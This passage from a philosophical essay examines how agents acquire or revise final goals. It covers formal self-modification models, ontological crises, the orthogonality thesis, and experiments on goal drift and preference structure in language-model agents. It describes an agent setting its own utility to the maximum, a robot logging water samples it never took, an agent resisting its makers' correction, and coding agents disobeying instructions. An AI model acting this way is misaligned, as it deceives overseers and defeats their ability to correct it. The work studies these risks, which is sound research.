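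People often have ends like the self-referring function, which Omohundro thought was obscure. In her third year, the accountant wanted to be someone who cared about the river. Bostrom described an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that acts from compassion. He also mentioned people who don't much like children but decide to have one because they expect to love their own. These cases are consistent with Omohundro's argument, because in each one the new end serves something the agent already wants.

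### A robot that can rewrite its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematical form and found that it depends on how the agent values the future. At each step in their model, the agent chooses both an action and the utility function it will have next. They compared three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that point.
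- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function, but predicts that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to its program.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present function, but correctly predicts how it would act after the change.

Everitt and colleagues imagined a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility permanently to 1, the maximum. We can give the river robot the same opportunity and follow it for three days. Its original utility function scores a day of patrolling at 0.8 and a day at the mooring at 0.1. The new function scores every day at 1. A robot with the new function would gain nothing by leaving the mooring, so we assume it would stay there. On the first day the robot decides whether to switch functions, and it patrols that day whatever it decides.

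If u₁ is the original function and u₂, u₃ and u₄ are the ones the robot chooses on successive days, the hedonistic robot adds up u₂(day 1) + u₃(day 2) + u₄(day 3). The ignorant and realistic robots both add up u₁(day 1) + u₁(day 2) + u₁(day 3), but they predict different things for days 2 and 3. (The full model also gives less weight to later days.)

| Robot | Score if it keeps the old function | Score if it switches | Choice |
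|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.0 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0 | Keep |

The ignorant robot mistakenly expects to go on patrolling after the switch, so it sees no difference between the options and may switch by accident. The hedonistic robot would switch even if it knew it would spend its days at the mooring, because those days are perfect by the new function. It is like an accountant who takes a pill that will make her delighted with any river, however filthy.

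Everitt and colleagues proved that these results hold generally. Switching to a function that is always satisfied is an optimal choice for any hedonistic agent. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only change itself in ways that leave it acting just as well by its original standard. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. That condition would also stop the ignorant robot from switching, since both of its options score 2.4. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent is safe even without this condition.

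The proof assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to which utility function it has, and that no utility function refers to the agent's own choice of utility functions. These assumptions are reasonable for a first model, but they rule out most of Omohundro's and Bostrom's exceptions.

Suppose the council will scrap the robot tonight unless it switches to a function that rewards photographs of birds. While looking for birds it would still take some water samples, enough to score 0.4 a day by its original function. If it keeps that function, it scores 0.8 today and nothing afterwards. If it switches, it scores 0.8 today and 0.4 on each of the next two days, for a total of 1.6, so a realistic robot will switch.

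The robot would then photograph birds even if the council withdrew its threat, and its program would contain no further purpose for the photographs. Photographing birds would have the form of a new ultimate end. But the threat, like Kate's wish for a career, was only a reason to acquire some new end, and nothing about herons counted in favour of photographing them. An agent that judges every change by its present utility function can acquire new ultimate ends, but the function gives it only this kind of reason to do so.

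Everitt and colleagues noted that their result doesn't rule out tampering, even by a realistic robot, with the evidence its function depends on. If the function counts the samples in the robot's log, the robot might record samples that it never took. And if the makers got the original function wrong, the robot will resist their attempts to correct that function.

### When a goal no longer fits the world

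A realistic agent has to apply its current utility function to the future it predicts. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens when it can no longer do this. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not include them at all. De Blanc called an agent's model of its environment its ontology, and he called this problem an ontological crisis.

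He worked through a simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five positions. Most of us would say it should still go to the right-hand end, but the old function gives no score to a fifth position.

De Blanc's solution was to look for the best translation between the two models. A computer searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let each model predict the results of moving and the sensor readings as nearly as possible as the other model does. The best of ten searches matched the positions like this:

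| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Each new position's score is the average score of the old positions it corresponds to, weighted by these probabilities. The right-hand end therefore still scores 1, and the other positions still score 0.

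The result is less obvious if the agent's original goal was to stand one place short of the right-hand end, at position 3 in the old model. The same map gives position 4 in the new model a score of 1 and position 3 a score of about 0.5. The agent has acquired a half-strength preference for the middle of the corridor, though its makers gave it no partial preferences and the middle has no feature that would justify one. De Blanc said that his method was ad hoc and would take too much computing for large models.

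A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc disliked this solution because designers want changes in the world, and readings are only evidence of those changes.

In a footnote on de Blanc's problem, Bostrom described the agent as transposing its old goal into its new model. That seems right for the corridor, but some goals have several equally good translations. Suppose the robot's goal is to find the source of the ammonia, and it learns that the ammonia seeps out of forty fields. It could look for the field that leaks most, map all forty, or give up because there is no single source. Omohundro's argument can't settle this, since the robot can't tell which option would preserve its goal. The council could settle it by remembering why it wanted the source found.

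The accountant might face a similar crisis if she learned that Victorian engineers had moved the river and that its old bed is now a ditch behind the supermarket. She would have to decide whether she cares about the present river or the old bed. Unlike the robot, she can think about what she valued in the river, such as the kingfishers and otters, which aren't in the ditch.

### Does intelligence lead to better goals?

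Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, such as calculating the digits of pi for ever. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He therefore argued against relying on a very intelligent machine to see that counting grains of sand is pointless and stop, as people sometimes hope it would.

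He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, a stronger standing desire might override them, or an intelligent agent might never form those beliefs. Bostrom discussed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no view on that, because the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

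Engineers generally call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, but philosophers usually mean the stronger capacity to decide for oneself what to aim at. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argued against the usual view that an AI would keep its final goal, claiming that a generally intelligent AI might well change it as it came to understand the world better. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020) describes his view as being that this change would depend on a complex understanding of the goal and that the system's values would control the change.

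An obvious reply is that those values must then be the system's real final goals. If it gives up monitoring the river because it values healthy wildlife, monitoring was only a means, and its ultimate end hasn't changed.

That reply is convincing if the values form a single, complete ranking, but they need not. If, as Watson thought, a person judges each of her values by the others, she might replace most of them over many years. A system with several partly conflicting values could do the same. Since it would start without a complete utility function, Omohundro's argument would not apply to it directly. Omohundro could answer that the system would soon combine its values into one function, but several functions might fit its old values equally well, and it would have to choose among them.

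Totschnig's view faces a more serious difficulty. Everitt and colleagues observed that if a realistic agent's utility function changes as it learns about values, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Similarly, an agent that expects further thought to make it give up its goal has a reason, based on that goal, to avoid thinking further. People sometimes do this, as when a man won't visit a slaughterhouse because he wants to keep enjoying bacon. An agent would risk losing its goals by thinking them over only if it already valued doing so.

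The philosopher Steve Petersen, in "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017), argued that some agents couldn't avoid reasoning about what their own goals are, because designers can't write down a complex goal such as human welfare in full and a machine would have to learn it. Petersen thought the machine would do this by looking for coherence. He also thought there are no sharp lines between one agent's goals and another's, so this reasoning might lead the machine to take other agents' goals into account.

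The first part of this argument is plausible. The second is more optimistic, because what coheres best depends on the goals an agent starts with. The accountant can see that her plans for next spring resemble the volunteer's, since both involve a stretch of water and many Saturdays, but this doesn't make her any more inclined to abolish the regatta.

None of this refutes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The thesis doesn't imply that an agent will keep the same goal as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom supported that claim separately, with a version of Omohundro's argument. So Totschnig could be right that some intelligent agents would revise their final goals, while Bostrom is right that others could calculate the digits of pi with great skill and never question that goal.

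### Drift in language-model agents

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models keep to an assigned goal over a long task. The study put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model began with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and then traded shares for many simulated quarters.

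In one set of tests, the model received news reports and emails from investors that encouraged it to pursue the opposite goal but didn't directly instruct it to. Arike and colleagues measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that the model invested in suitable companies, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a drift score of 0.2. With ordinary instructions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the model that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly.

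Another set of tests is closer to the accountant's story. The model's lasting goal was to reduce emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, and then return to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system turns an instrumental goal into a permanent one. The longer the models pursued profit, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest tests it sometimes failed to sell a few.

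GPT-4o mini may have been repeating its earlier behaviour rather than pursuing profit for its own sake. When Arike and colleagues combined the switch with pressure from investors and then asked the model what its goal was, it usually gave one that conflicted with its assigned goal. But they also replaced the models' earlier messages with nonsense, and found that a longer run of nonsense made the models more likely to fail at the task. They took this as tentative evidence that the models were mostly repeating patterns from earlier in the conversation. If so, GPT-4o mini kept its profitable shares because it had been buying such shares for many turns, and its behaviour need not have depended on anything it had learned about profit. Similarly, the accountant might drive to the library car park out of habit on a Saturday when the clean-up starts somewhere else.

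Newer models drift less on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift in any of them over 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its assigned goal, several kept pursuing the wrong goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned one. This also suggests that the text of the conversation caused the drift, because the models that took over had not pursued the wrong goal before.

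Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the opening instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may not have noticed the change, in which case they were not protecting their old goal, because an agent can protect a goal only if it notices a threat to it. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers was much better at switching to the new goal. If profit had become its ultimate end, then by Omohundro's argument it should have resisted the change.

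Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) ran a different kind of test in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row. In one version, the instructions were to skip a security check to save time, while comments in the code gave arguments for keeping it. GPT-5 mini disobeyed more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. It didn't drift this way when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

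Saebo and colleagues concluded that models are more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicts with values they hold strongly. GPT-5 mini therefore seems to have returned to a preference it had acquired in training rather than adopted a new one. It may also have taken the comments as evidence of what its employers really wanted, as a new employee might. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control (2026)* notes that researchers still have no standard way to tell drift from sensible adaptation.

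The models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may behave differently. The experiments are poor evidence of a new ultimate end, because the models received no further training during the task and the drift depended on what was in the conversation. An ultimate end should persist when circumstances change, as the accountant's concern for rivers would if she moved to another town, but the supposed new end would be gone in a new conversation with the same model.

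### Do language models have consistent preferences?

The drift experiments began with an assigned goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead asked what language models prefer when they haven't been given a goal. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of them. They then tried to fit a utility function to each model's choices.

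Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they represented the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

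Functions of this kind fitted the larger models better. A model that chose at random would have cyclic preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For example, it might prefer the parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle, and the bicycle to the parrot. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets produced a cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

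Consistency alone can't establish this, because a program that always chose whichever description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger models' preferences between gambles roughly matched the expected utility of the possible results, and that their preferences between situations partly reflected what each was likely to lead to. These findings are better evidence because an alphabetical rule would explain neither of them.

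The method has weaknesses, though. The models had to answer "A" or "B" and couldn't say they had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent, even if its answers didn't depend on the outcomes. Saebo and colleagues describe the results of several other 2025 studies as mixed: models seem to share some core values, but how well they keep to them depends on the context.

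The answers can also conflict with a model's other answers. The fitted functions imply that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues noted that it may deny any such preference when asked directly. As Davidson argued about people, we would need to know how GPT-4o interpreted the questions before deciding which answer, if either, shows what it prefers.

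In a test that bears directly on goal preservation, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed, much as Jeffrey's smoker considered a future in which he preferred to abstain. Larger models were more inclined to rank such a future low if it reversed a strong preference. We would expect this from Omohundro's argument, but choosing an answer on a questionnaire is very different from protecting one's goals. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that their results don't indicate that present-day models actively resist changes to their values.

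Even if we accept that these models have values, the study doesn't show that they *adopted* any. It measured each model's preferences after training, and Mazeika and colleagues suspected that larger models have similar preferences because they learned from much the same text. A child who picks up her parents' politics may have consistent opinions without having reasoned her way to them. Changing the facts, as in the test with the fish pass, could help show whether a model had a reason for an end. To show that it had adopted the end, researchers would also have to establish that it previously lacked the preference and that the preference outlasted the conversation.
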